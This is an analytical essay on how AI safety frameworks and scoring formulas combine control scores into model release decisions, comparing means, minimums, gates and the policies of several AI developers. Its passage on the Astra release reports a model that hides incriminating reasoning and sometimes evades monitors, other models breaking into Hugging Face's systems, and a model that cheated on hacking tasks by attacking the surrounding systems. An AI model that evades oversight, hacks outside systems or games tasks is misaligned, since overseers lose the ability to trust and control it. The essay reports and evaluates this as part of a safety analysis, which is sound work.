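Another way to discourage weak spots is to start with the arithmetic mean and subtract a penalty for uneven scores. Mazziotta and Pareto (2017), in *Measuring Well-Being Over Time*, describe an index of this kind that the Italian and Mexican statistical offices use for regional well-being:

score = M − S × (S/M).

M is the mean of one system's scores, and S is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. System A has a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so its penalty is 0.28 × 0.28/0.76 = 0.10, which lowers its score to 0.66. System B's scores have no spread, so its penalty is zero and its score stays at 0.70.

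That result depends on the scale. The index first converts every indicator to a range of roughly 70 to 130. If a score of 0 becomes 70 and a score of 1 becomes 130, System A gets 113.2 and System B gets 112.0, so A is ahead again. The conversion increases the mean by a larger factor than the spread, which shrinks the penalty. The geometric mean has the same problem, giving A 114.2 and B 112.0 on the new scale. Anyone who uses either formula needs a scale on which zero means no protection. The minimum puts System B first on both scales.

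A penalty for imbalance can also lower the overall score when a control improves. Suppose four controls score 0.4 and the fifth 0.9. The penalised mean is 0.42. If the developer improves the fifth control to 1.0, the mean rises by 0.02 but the penalty rises by more, and the score falls to 0.41. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), in *A new class of composite indicators*, extend the penalty to the whole power-mean family and show that the resulting scores are "weakly monotone". This guarantees only that the score won't fall if every indicator rises by the same amount. That guarantee may be enough for an index that treats balance as a goal in itself, but in a release decision such a score would give a developer a reason to leave a strong control alone, or even weaken it.

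Mazziotta and Pareto ranked 30 countries on life expectancy, education, employment and income under three rules, then left out one indicator at a time to see how much each influenced the rankings. Under the minimum, removing life expectancy changed the rank of only three countries, while removing income moved countries by an average of 3.2 places. Under the penalised mean, every indicator mattered about equally, with average shifts between 1.5 and 2.1 places. The minimum also gave Greece, Mexico and Portugal the same score of zero, because each was last on at least one indicator and the method scored last place as zero.

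Mariani and colleagues found that for the 2019 Human Development Index, the geometric mean produced the ranking closest to those from other orders. This makes it a reasonable compromise when an index's builders can't defend a particular order. But closeness to other formulas is weak support for using it in a safety score, because all of them might fit the controls badly.

### Counting wins

Pairwise outranking compares systems two at a time instead of adding or multiplying their scores. For each pair, the analyst adds up the weights of the controls on which each system does better, and the system with the larger total wins. With equal weights, System A beats System B by 0.8 to 0.2. The Copeland score, a common way to rank more than two systems, is a system's number of wins minus its number of losses.

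Caperna points out that the method needs no common scale and can mix measured rates with ratings and yes-or-no answers. The weights also express importance, as most people intend them to. However, according to Munda and Nardo, a rule of this kind may lose information about how large each option's advantage is.

That loss is serious for safety controls. System A would still win by 0.8 to 0.2 if its theft protection scored zero. Caperna calls the method fully non-compensatory, which is true in the sense that no advantage on one control, however large, can offset a loss on another. But a system can still win with narrow advantages on four controls despite failing badly on the fifth. System B wins only if theft protection has more than half of the total weight.

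Wins can also go round in a circle, as in this example with three equally weighted controls:

| | Control 1 | Control 2 | Control 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| System Y | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| System Z | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Y beats X on two controls out of three, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. Each has one win and one loss, so the Copeland scores are all zero.

Caperna warns that the method works poorly with few units, and a release decision usually concerns only one system. A committee could compare that system with an invented benchmark that scores 0.6 on every control. System A would beat the benchmark by 0.8 to 0.2, and System B would beat it by 1 to 0. If the committee then required a win on every control, it would in effect be setting a floor of 0.6 for each one.

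### The Human Development Index changes its formula

The best-documented argument about this choice concerns the Human Development Index. Until 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) took the arithmetic mean of three scores, for life expectancy (L), schooling (S) and income (Y). It then switched to the geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets the two formulas side by side:

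old index = (L + S + Y)/3

new index = (L × S × Y)^(1/3).

Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) had proposed the change in a research paper for the UNDP. Rodríguez, who was then head of research at the office that publishes the index, explained the reasons for it in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the old formula, the value of an improvement in health did not depend on how healthy people already were. Rodríguez gives the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic, which should put more emphasis on health than before. A formula with fixed exchange rates can't reflect that.

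Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, found that under the index's new formula, an extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe could therefore have raised its score by adding 52 cents to average annual income while cutting average life expectancy by a year. The new formula lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

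This happens because the geometric mean's exchange rate depends on the ratio between the scores. Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that an extra half dollar raised it by the same proportion as an extra year of life raised the life expectancy score. Safety scores can behave in the same way. If theft protection scores 0.01 and refusal training scores 0.9, doubling the first to 0.02 and halving the second to 0.45 leaves the geometric mean unchanged, even though the company would stop only one more theft in a hundred and lose half of its refusals.

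Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities, meaning people's ability to lead lives they value, and does not put a price on life. Income adds a great deal to capabilities in a very poor country and almost nothing in a rich one, so we should expect a large gap in exchange rates. Rodríguez also said that the change had made little difference to Africa's position, since its average index was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

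In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion pointed out that, in this defence, Rodríguez dismissed the calculation of exchange rates as irrelevant, yet justified the new formula by saying that the old one had the wrong kind. Ravallion's objection seems right, because anyone who changes a formula to change its exchange rates should be willing to look at the new ones.

Anand objects on different grounds, arguing that a year of life should count the same for everyone, but that under the new formula a given gain in life expectancy adds more to the index in a rich, well-educated country than in a poor one. The later article *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposes an alternative formula. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*,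 the formulas Ravallion favours have more sensible trade-offs than the official index but produce less sensible rankings.

A safety committee can run both of those checks before it adopts a formula, since a formula may pass one and fail the other. The committee can calculate how much improvement in one control would make up for a small loss in another, at both low and high scores, and see how the formula ranks a few invented systems whose order everyone agrees on.

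### A short proof about weighted averages

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a misplaced decimal point in one amount can matter more than a hundred misspelt words. Lonkar proves that for any weighted average in which every weight is above zero, some system will have a higher average than another despite being worse on the critical item.

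To prove this, let w be the weight of the critical item. Suppose the first system scores 0 on that item and 1 on every other item, so its average is 1 − w. Suppose the second system scores b on every item, where 0 < b < 1 − w. The first system then has the higher average (1 − w against b) but the lower score on the critical item (0 against b). With five equal weights, for example, the first system averages 0.8 and beats a system that scores 0.79 on every item.

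This shows that such pairs exist, but not how often they occur among real systems. Lonkar adds that composite scores are still useful for ranking systems that have already met the essential requirements.

The other formulas can also give a higher score to a system that is worse on the critical control. A system that scores 0.1 on the critical control and 1 on four others has a geometric mean of 0.63, which is higher than that of a system that scores 0.6 on everything. Even under the minimum, a system that scores 0.5 on everything ranks above one that scores 0.9 on the critical control and 0.1 on a minor one.

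A pass mark of 0.75 on the minimum score guarantees that every control scores at least 0.75, but the same pass mark on the average of five equally weighted controls allows any one of them to be missing. The proof is therefore a good argument against approving systems on an average alone, but a much weaker argument against using an average to rank them.

Lonkar's own rule for approval has two parts. The average must reach a threshold, and the error rate on each critical item must stay below a limit. For the second part Lonkar uses the upper end of a confidence interval, which allows for luck in a small test. If n independent trials produce no errors, the upper bound at confidence level 1 − α is

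1 − α^(1/n).

It would take 2,995 trials without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that a control's error rate is below one in a thousand. A control that made no mistakes in 100 trials could still have an error rate of almost 3%.

### Google's ML Test Score

Engineers at Google used a weakest-link rule to judge readiness well before current AI systems existed. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems such as those that predict clicks on advertisements. Each of its four sections (data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring) has seven tests. One test checks that the team can quickly return to an earlier version of the model. Another checks that the model works well enough for important groups of users, such as those in a single country.

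A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for having it run automatically and repeatedly. The points add up within each section, and the final score is the lowest of the four sums. A system that scores zero is "more of a research project than a productionized system". Scores above 3 and up to 5 are appropriate for mission-critical systems, and anything above 5 is exceptional.

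Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they considered all four sections important and wanted teams to work on all of them. A team with section sums of 6, 6, 6 and 1 scores 1, while a team with 3 in every section scores 3. The first team scores lower even though it earned 19 points in total and the second earned 12.

If an engineer on the first team automates another infrastructure test, the work is useful but the final score stays at 1. Breck and colleagues worried that hiding individual effort in this way might affect whether teams adopted the score, and said that this remained to be seen. One remedy would be to publish all four sums next to the minimum, which would show the engineer's work without changing the verdict.

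Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams across Google. No single test was used by more than 80% of them. The questions helped teams find problems. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that produced the model's inputs, and another realised that it had no way to notice poor predictions confined to one country. A good checklist would have brought these benefits under any scoring formula. Breck and colleagues did not use the interviews to test whether systems with higher scores failed less often, though they say the scores broadly matched other impressions of the systems.

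The rule is less strict than it looks, because points from some tests can fully make up for skipping others within a section. A team can earn 5 points for monitoring without checking that the model receives the same inputs in use as it did in training. Breck and colleagues report that such mismatches had caused problems for many teams, and that the test for them was among the least used. Teams also earn points for running a test whatever its result, so most points show that a check is in place, not that the system passes it.

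### Readiness scores from 2026

Some newer schemes combine a mean with blocking rules, so that a good overall score can't outweigh certain failures. The ProofAgent Index, from *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, takes the geometric mean of four scores from 0 to 100: the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, compliance, and governance. It then applies a cap:

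final score = min(geometric mean, cap).

The cap is normally 100. It drops to 64, one point below the threshold for "ready with caveats", if the agent triggers a hard block, such as a prohibited use, a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence. An agent with 95 on all four scores and one prohibited use would get 64. Each agent's report also gives the score before the cap, so that a team working on a blocked agent can see whether new versions are improving.

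The paper, whose author works at ProofAgent.ai, tests the index on twelve agents in healthcare and finance. Each agent's score came from 25 turns of adversarial testing, and another 10 turns with different traps determined whether it passed or failed. Eight failed and four passed. The paper measures success as the chance that a randomly chosen failing agent scores lower than a randomly chosen passing one, counting ties as half. It reports 0.98 for the full index, 0.97 without the cap, 0.94 for an arithmetic mean of the four scores and 0.80 for the behaviour score alone. It concludes that the extra dimensions and the cap improve the prediction.

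The twelve sets of scores printed in the same paper do not support this. Removing the cap makes no difference to them, because every blocked agent already had a geometric mean below 57. The behaviour score perfectly separates the agents that failed, which scored at most 52.04, from those that passed, which scored at least 96. This gives 1.00, not 0.80. The geometric mean gives 0.98 and the arithmetic mean 0.97, and the difference comes from a single pair of agents.

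That pair shows what a geometric mean still allows:

| | Behaviour | Context | Compliance | Governance | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare agent, weak model | 52.04 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80.0 | 82.3 | failed |
| Finance agent, mid-level model | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.0 | 80.5 | passed |

The failing agent ranks first under the arithmetic mean and ties under the geometric mean. Good paperwork and instructions raised an agent with poor behaviour to "ready with caveats". Requiring a behaviour score of at least 60 would have prevented this without changing the formula. Twelve agents are too few to show which mean is better, but on this evidence the choice of mean mattered less than a minimum behaviour score would have.

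*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) scores applications built on language models with a weighted arithmetic mean of up to six measures, including task success, policy compliance, cost and response time. The weights depend on the team's priorities, and policy compliance gets between 15% and 25%. Policy compliance is also a gate in the automated checks before a release, so an application that violates policy fails regardless of its mean.

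The gate matters because an application that broke every policy rule but was otherwise perfect would still score 0.75 with the weights for cautious teams. In Maiorano's tests on customer-support and IT tickets, removing key safety instructions lowered policy compliance by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate rejected those versions. These failures were deliberately severe, so the tests provide little evidence of how the gate handles borderline cases.

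The mean includes only the measures that are present, so missing evidence is again a problem. If nobody had measured policy compliance, the same application would score 1. Maiorano's software lists the missing measures next to the score, which helps only if someone reads the list. ProofAgent is stricter and blocks a release until the missing evidence arrives.

### A third layer that lowers the score

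All of these formulas assume that a weak control is bad news. Consider two redundant layers that each catch 90% of attacks and fail independently. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The developer adds a third independent layer that catches only 40%. The combined miss rate falls to

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

The new layer stops 40% of the attacks that used to get through, but every power-mean formula gives the system a lower score than before.

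| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get through | 1% | 0.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Taking the minimum score works worst here, because a developer that needs at least 0.6 on every control could pass by switching off the third layer, even though that would let two thirds more attacks through. It could also pass by leaving the layer running but omitting it from the list, which would leave the committee knowing less about the system.

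Some scepticism about the third layer may be justified, since it might block legitimate users, or people might trust it and relax the other two. A committee should examine such problems directly. The scores fall only because 0.4 is less than 0.9, not because of any of these problems.

The remedy is to combine redundant controls before applying any other rule. The three layers become one entry with a score of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994, up from 0.99. If a shared weakness can make the layers fail together (a common-cause failure), the measured share of attacks that all three miss should replace 0.006.

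### Fitting the rule to the structure

The weakest-link rule suits jointly necessary controls better, but it can still give them too high a score. In the earlier example of three data centres, the minimum is 0.9, but if the sites' defences are independent, they stop only 73% of thieves who try all three. The minimum would be correct if the sites always failed together, or if a thief made one attempt and picked the least protected site.

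With equal weights, none of the formulas in this section depends on which control is weak. If we swap two of System A's scores, so that refusal training gets 0.2 and theft protection 0.9, its arithmetic mean, geometric mean, penalised mean and minimum all stay the same, and it still beats System B by 0.8 to 0.2 in a pairwise comparison. But its expected harm falls from 8.1 units a year to 1.8, assuming, as in the earlier calculation, that the controls are independent and there is one theft attempt every ten years.

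The geometric mean would also lead the developer to work on the wrong control in the swapped system. It counts one point of refusal training as much as 4.5 points of theft protection, even though a point of theft protection reduces expected harm ten times as much as a point of refusal training.

So the committee should first combine the controls on each harm pathway according to how they depend on one another. This gives one score per pathway:

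| | Misuse | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9999 | 0.2 |
| System A with the two scores swapped | 0.9992 | 0.9 |
| System B | 0.9919 | 0.7 |

Averaging the two columns would make little sense, since stopping more misuse does nothing to stop a thief. If the committee has estimates of attack rates and harm, it can add up the expected harm. Without them, it can require a minimum score on each pathway, and the minimum should be much higher where attempts are frequent. For example, System B has a misuse score of 0.9919, but with 1,000 attempts a year it still lets about eight through.

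Multiplying scores requires measured rates. If the committee has only ratings, such as low, medium and high on a shared scale, it can take the lowest rating for controls that must all work and the highest for controls that back each other up. Taking the highest rating leaves out any protection the backup adds, which is cautious when nobody has tested the controls together. The multiplication rules in the table assume that controls fail independently, so the committee should use a measured joint rate instead wherever one exists.

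| Relationship | Rule for measured rates | Example | Arithmetic mean and minimum of the same scores | Rule for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly necessary | Multiply the scores | Three data centres at 0.9 give 0.73 | 0.90 and 0.90 | Take the lowest |
| Redundant | Multiply the miss rates and subtract the result from 1 | Layers at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.994 | 0.73 and 0.40 | Take the highest |
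| Enabling | Multiply its score by the score of each control that depends on it | Logs at 0.8 and a monitor at 0.9 give 0.72 | 0.85 and 0.80 | Take the lower of the two |

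## Setting gates and tiers for the deployment decision

A committee with one score per harm pathway still has to decide how high each score must be and which low scores should block a release regardless of the others.

### Which controls deserve a gate

A control is a strong candidate for a gate if harm follows whenever it fails. System A's theft protection qualifies because no other control stops a thief. Refusal training is a poor candidate there because three other controls stop the same misuse, so a gate on refusals alone could reject a system that lets almost no misuse through. When several controls stop the same misuse, the gate should apply to their combined score.

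It makes sense to set a separate minimum for logs, even though incomplete logs already lower the combined score for misuse, because the company also needs logs to notice an attack after release and work out how it happened.

It also matters whether the company can undo a failure, since it can patch a jailbreak but can't get stolen weights back. And the evidence has to be reliable enough to justify blocking a release. If two careful raters often differ by a whole level, a gate on their rating makes the release depend on who did the rating.

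Every extra gate adds a chance of rejecting a sound system. If a sound system has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it passes ten gates 60% of the time and twenty gates 36% of the time. Allowing retests makes an inadequate system more likely to pass. A system that falls short but has a 20% chance of passing by luck will pass at least once in three attempts 49% of the time. A committee that allows retests should therefore pool the results of all attempts, unless the developer has changed the system in between.

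### Where to put the threshold

A threshold should come from the amount of harm the committee is willing to accept. Suppose it accepts at most T units of expected harm a year on a pathway that sees N attempts a year, each doing h units of harm if it succeeds. The pathway's score s, the share of attempts stopped, must then satisfy

s ≥ 1 − T/(N × h).

In the running example, thieves try once every ten years and a theft does 100 units of harm, so N × h is 10. Misusers try 1,000 times a year and each successful misuse does one unit of harm, so N × h is 1,000. If the committee accepts two units of harm a year on each pathway, the thresholds are 0.8 for theft and 0.998 for misuse. System A passes on misuse (0.9999) but fails on theft (0.2). System B fails on both misuse (0.9919) and theft (0.7). System A would pass on both if its refusal and theft scores were swapped.

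When someone proposes a round number as a minimum, the formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how much harm it would allow. For example, a minimum of 0.6 on both pathways would allow 4 units of harm a year from theft but 400 from misuse.

Estimates of N and h are often little better than guesses, especially for harms that have never happened. Both values also change over time. If theft attempts double, the threshold for theft rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A more capable model may increase both the number of attempts and the harm from each, so a threshold that was right for last year's model can be too low for this year's. This is the main reason AI companies tie their safeguards to measured capabilities.

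### Near the line

Suppose a gate requires a misuse classifier to block at least 90% of harmful answers. A test uses only a sample of prompts, so luck affects the result. The table gives the chance of passing under three versions of the test.

| True block rate | 200 prompts, must block 90% | 2,000 prompts, must block 90% | 200 prompts, must block 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 23% | under 1% | under 1% |
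| 92% | 88% | over 99% | 18% |
| 96% | over 99% | over 99% | 94% |

With 200 prompts, almost a quarter of classifiers that fall slightly short would pass, and about one in eight that are slightly better than required would fail. A larger test would prevent most of these errors. If that isn't possible, the alternative in the last column is to require 94%, the lowest result on 200 prompts that shows, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 90%. This requirement almost never lets a bad classifier pass, but it also rejects most classifiers whose true rate is 92%.

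The committee has to decide which mistake is worse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes erring on the side of caution about dangerous capabilities. The company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

Thresholds also change where developers put their effort. If the floor is 0.6, a developer that scores 0.59 needs only 0.01 more to pass, but raising a score from 0.61 to 0.91 doesn't change the verdict. If developers respond to this incentive, scores will collect just above the floor, where luck in testing has the most influence on the verdict. Developers may also tailor their work to the test, for example by training the classifier on prompts like the ones the testers use. Using new prompts for each assessment makes this harder. Reporting the score alongside the verdict gives developers some reason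 to keep improving after they pass.

A middle verdict of "ready on conditions" makes small errors matter less, because a small error in either direction then shifts the decision to the next verdict instead of all the way between "not ready" and "ready". The committee then needs a rule for which shortcomings can be handled as conditions.

### Every item or enough points

A tier can require every item on a list or a certain number of points from it. If every item is required, a developer that misses one trivial item fails the tier, just as it would if it missed half the list. This puts pressure on assessors to interpret trivial items generously. A tier based on points lets a developer make up for a missed item with others, but the developer can then reach the tier by completing the easy items and leaving the hard one undone.

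The US defence department uses both kinds in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sets security levels for contractors that handle sensitive government information. Level 1 is all or nothing. Level 2 has 110 requirements and a score. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the June 2026 text in a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of federal regulations, a company starts with 110 points and loses some for every requirement it doesn't meet:

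- Five points for a gap that could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information. This deduction applies to 42 requirements.
- Three points for a gap with a specific and confined effect (14 requirements).
- One point for a gap with a limited or indirect effect (51 requirements).
- Three or five points for multi-factor authentication and for encryption, depending on whether the company has them partly in place or not at all.

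The remaining requirement, an up-to-date security plan, has no point value because the assessor can't complete an assessment without it. A company that met only this requirement would score −203, so the score is not a percentage.

Final status at Level 2 requires meeting all 110 requirements. The score matters for conditional status, which lets a company hold contracts while it closes its remaining gaps. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the rule, sets the minimum score at 88 points, or 80% of the total, and allows no open item worth more than one point. The Net Effect's *Understanding POAMs in CMMC 2.0*, a consultant's summary, lists an exception for encryption that lacks federal validation, which may stay open although it is a three-point gap, and adds that no requirement that also belongs to Level 1 may stay open. The table applies these rules to six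 invented companies, none of which has a gap in a Level 1 requirement.

| Unmet requirements | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | final |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote and privileged users only | 107 | none |
| One five-point requirement | 105 | none |
| Unvalidated encryption and 19 one-point requirements | 88 | conditional |
| 22 one-point requirements | 88 | conditional |
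| 23 one-point requirements | 87 | none |

A company with 107 points can get no status while one with 88 gets conditional status, because a company can't leave any larger item open, however many points it has. The points only limit how many small gaps it can leave open at once.

Conditional status also has a 180-day limit (Federal Register, 2025). CustomsMobile reproduces the condition that the company must fix every gap and pass a closing assessment within that time. According to Pivot Point Security, a consultancy, assessment by an outside organisation is voluntary while the programme's second phase is suspended, but companies that assess themselves have the same 180 days.

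A committee deciding whether to release an AI model could borrow most of this design. Serious gaps would block the release, and minor ones could stay open for a fixed time if there were few of them. This would suit a hosted model, which the company can restrict or withdraw if a gap stays open too long, but not a model with published weights, because the company can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

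The scoring adds up gaps as if each caused harm independently, but several one-point gaps on the same harm pathway may together leave that pathway open. The committee can avoid this weakness by checking the list of open items against its fault trees.

Even this detailed rule leaves room for judgment. An assessor counts a requirement as met despite a temporary deficiency if the company is tracking and fixing it properly, or despite a lasting exception if the security plan describes it. The department's chief information officer can also accept a different measure as equally effective.

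### Four AI frameworks as aggregation rules

The safety frameworks of AI companies determine which combinations of findings lead to a release, though they don't use points. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is dated May 26, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act.

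| | Must hold jointly | Can be traded off | Left to judgment | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An adequate answer to every plausible known route to severe harm | Different safeguards on the same route | Whether the residual risk is small enough | The chief executive or a delegate, then the board |
| Anthropic, before 2026 | Every part of the standard that a capability triggers | Standard safeguards against vetting, for trusted partners | Whether the model has reached the capability | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
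| Anthropic, version 3 | Fewer fixed conditions | Safeguards and risks across all deployed models | Whether the overall risk is acceptable | Company leaders; a separate trust can request outside review |
| Google DeepMind | An adequate safety case for each critical capability reached | Safeguards within one safety case | Whether the case is adequate | The company's governance bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | Acceptable risk in each category and overall | Different measures against the same risk | The company's own criteria and safety margins | The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act |

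OpenAI's rule is structured like a fault tree. For misuse, the company must address every plausible known route to severe harm with one or more of three claims: that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that the people with access won't misuse it. For harm by the model itself, there are five possible claims, including that the model lacks the ability to act alone and that human and AI oversight will catch it. Every route needs at least one good claim, so strong refusals could make up for weak monitoring on the same route but not for an unguarded route elsewhere.

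Strong refusals can't replace any of the security practices that OpenAI requires for a model at the "High" level, which include layered defences, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits.

The policy calls for numbers in one place, where staff choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and set an efficacy threshold for it. The published policy doesn't give those thresholds. The results go into the Safeguards Report, which links each route to its safeguards, estimates the residual risk and notes any limitations in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to assess that risk, and its chair settles any disagreement.

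OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, and can also decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision.

A competitor's behaviour can lower the requirements too. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, it may adjust its own. It must first conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Under the scoring formulas in the earlier sections, another developer's release could not lower the requirements.

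The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters than the older policy, which is about thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers of capability, and OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, which the framework doesn't state as a number, the company must add safeguards or not deploy. It must also write down what could later invalidate its justification.

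### Astra reaches the Critical level

Astra tested the strictest requirement in OpenAI's policy. If a model has Critical cyber capability, version 2 requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused any work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for models meant for release. The largest planned training run was still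 on hold, but smaller-scale training and testing continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety policy. The large run restarted on August 28, and on September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

Whether this followed the rule depends on how one reads the rule. The August posts describe new requirements for isolating training environments, separating networks and monitoring the model's reasoning, and OpenAI could argue that these were the missing standard. But smaller-scale work continued while OpenAI was still putting them in place, and a strict reader would say that "halt" ruled this out. The threshold probably slowed development, but it is hard to tell by how much, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which other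 OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The release also involved a trade-off between controls. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and stays within its authorised limits more reliably, but it is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A gate requiring every control to be at least as good as in the previous model would have blocked Astra, but OpenAI's rule allows better alignment to make up for weaker monitoring.

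That compensation holds only if the evidence for better alignment doesn't depend on monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less there would also get fewer flags. Another test avoids most of this problem because it looked at actions. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried it in 56% of the tests and Astra never did, although a model may behave better when it suspects a trap.

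### Anthropic moves from levels to reports

Anthropic's older policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of safeguards that became compulsory when a model reached a given capability. A model that could give serious help with making biological weapons, for example, required the ASL-3 standards for deployment and security. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers for the deployment standard: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks. Trusted partners could get looser safeguards after vetting, which the company called a compensating control.

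Fixed tiers made it possible to check whether Anthropic had kept to its rules. In October 2024 the company reported several small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic said the delay had produced better tests, and it lengthened the testing interval to six months. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance.

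They also created pressure to loosen the standard. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual skill or access. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. A change made so soon before the standard first applied is hard to distinguish from weakening the standard so that the model would meet it, though the company described the revision as minor and it may be reasonable to exclude the attackers who are hardest to stop.

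By early 2026, capability thresholds were hard to use. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that less would depend on whether the model had reached the threshold.

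Version 3 extended that approach two weeks later by introducing Risk Reports, which estimate risk across all deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set safety goals. Adding up risk across models improves on judging each one against its own threshold, because several models that fall just below their thresholds can together pose a large risk.

The same rewrite dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if it could not meet a required standard. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also argued that some of the strongest safeguards are beyond what a single company can achieve. Both points have some force, but the change leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate,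 but a company under commercial pressure can choose not to pause without breaking any rule. Risk could also rise a little with each report without ever reaching a threshold that forces a decision.

Some checks have since been restored. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A critical review would make a poor decision harder to defend, but it wouldn't block a release.

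### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. When a model reaches a level for misuse, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Before general release, an internal governance body must find the case adequate for every misuse level the model has reached. A good case on cyberattacks therefore can't make up for a poor one on biological weapons. Within each case, the company may combine safeguards as it likes.

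The framework gives weaker status to protecting the model weights. It recommends a level of security for each capability, and argues that one developer's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. That may be true of the benefit to the world, but no other control can substitute for protecting the weights, and this reasoning makes that protection depend partly on what competitors do.

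The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a general rule for combining risks. A company that signs its safety chapter defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains why they are a sound basis for accepting or rejecting risk. It then has to judge whether each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If any of them is not, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

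The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for gains in capability after testing, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that attackers may get around. These are the errors that matter most near a threshold. But each company sets its own tiers and margin, so two companies could both follow the Code and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The Commission can challenge a company's reasoning, and under the AI Act it can ultimately restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

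### What counts as sufficient

All these frameworks state their final requirement with a word such as "sufficient", "adequate" or "acceptable". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguards sections of OpenAI's 2025 policy generally don't state a level of assurance, and concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". A company that wants to release a model can call almost any test result sufficient, and nobody outside the company can show that it broke its own rule.

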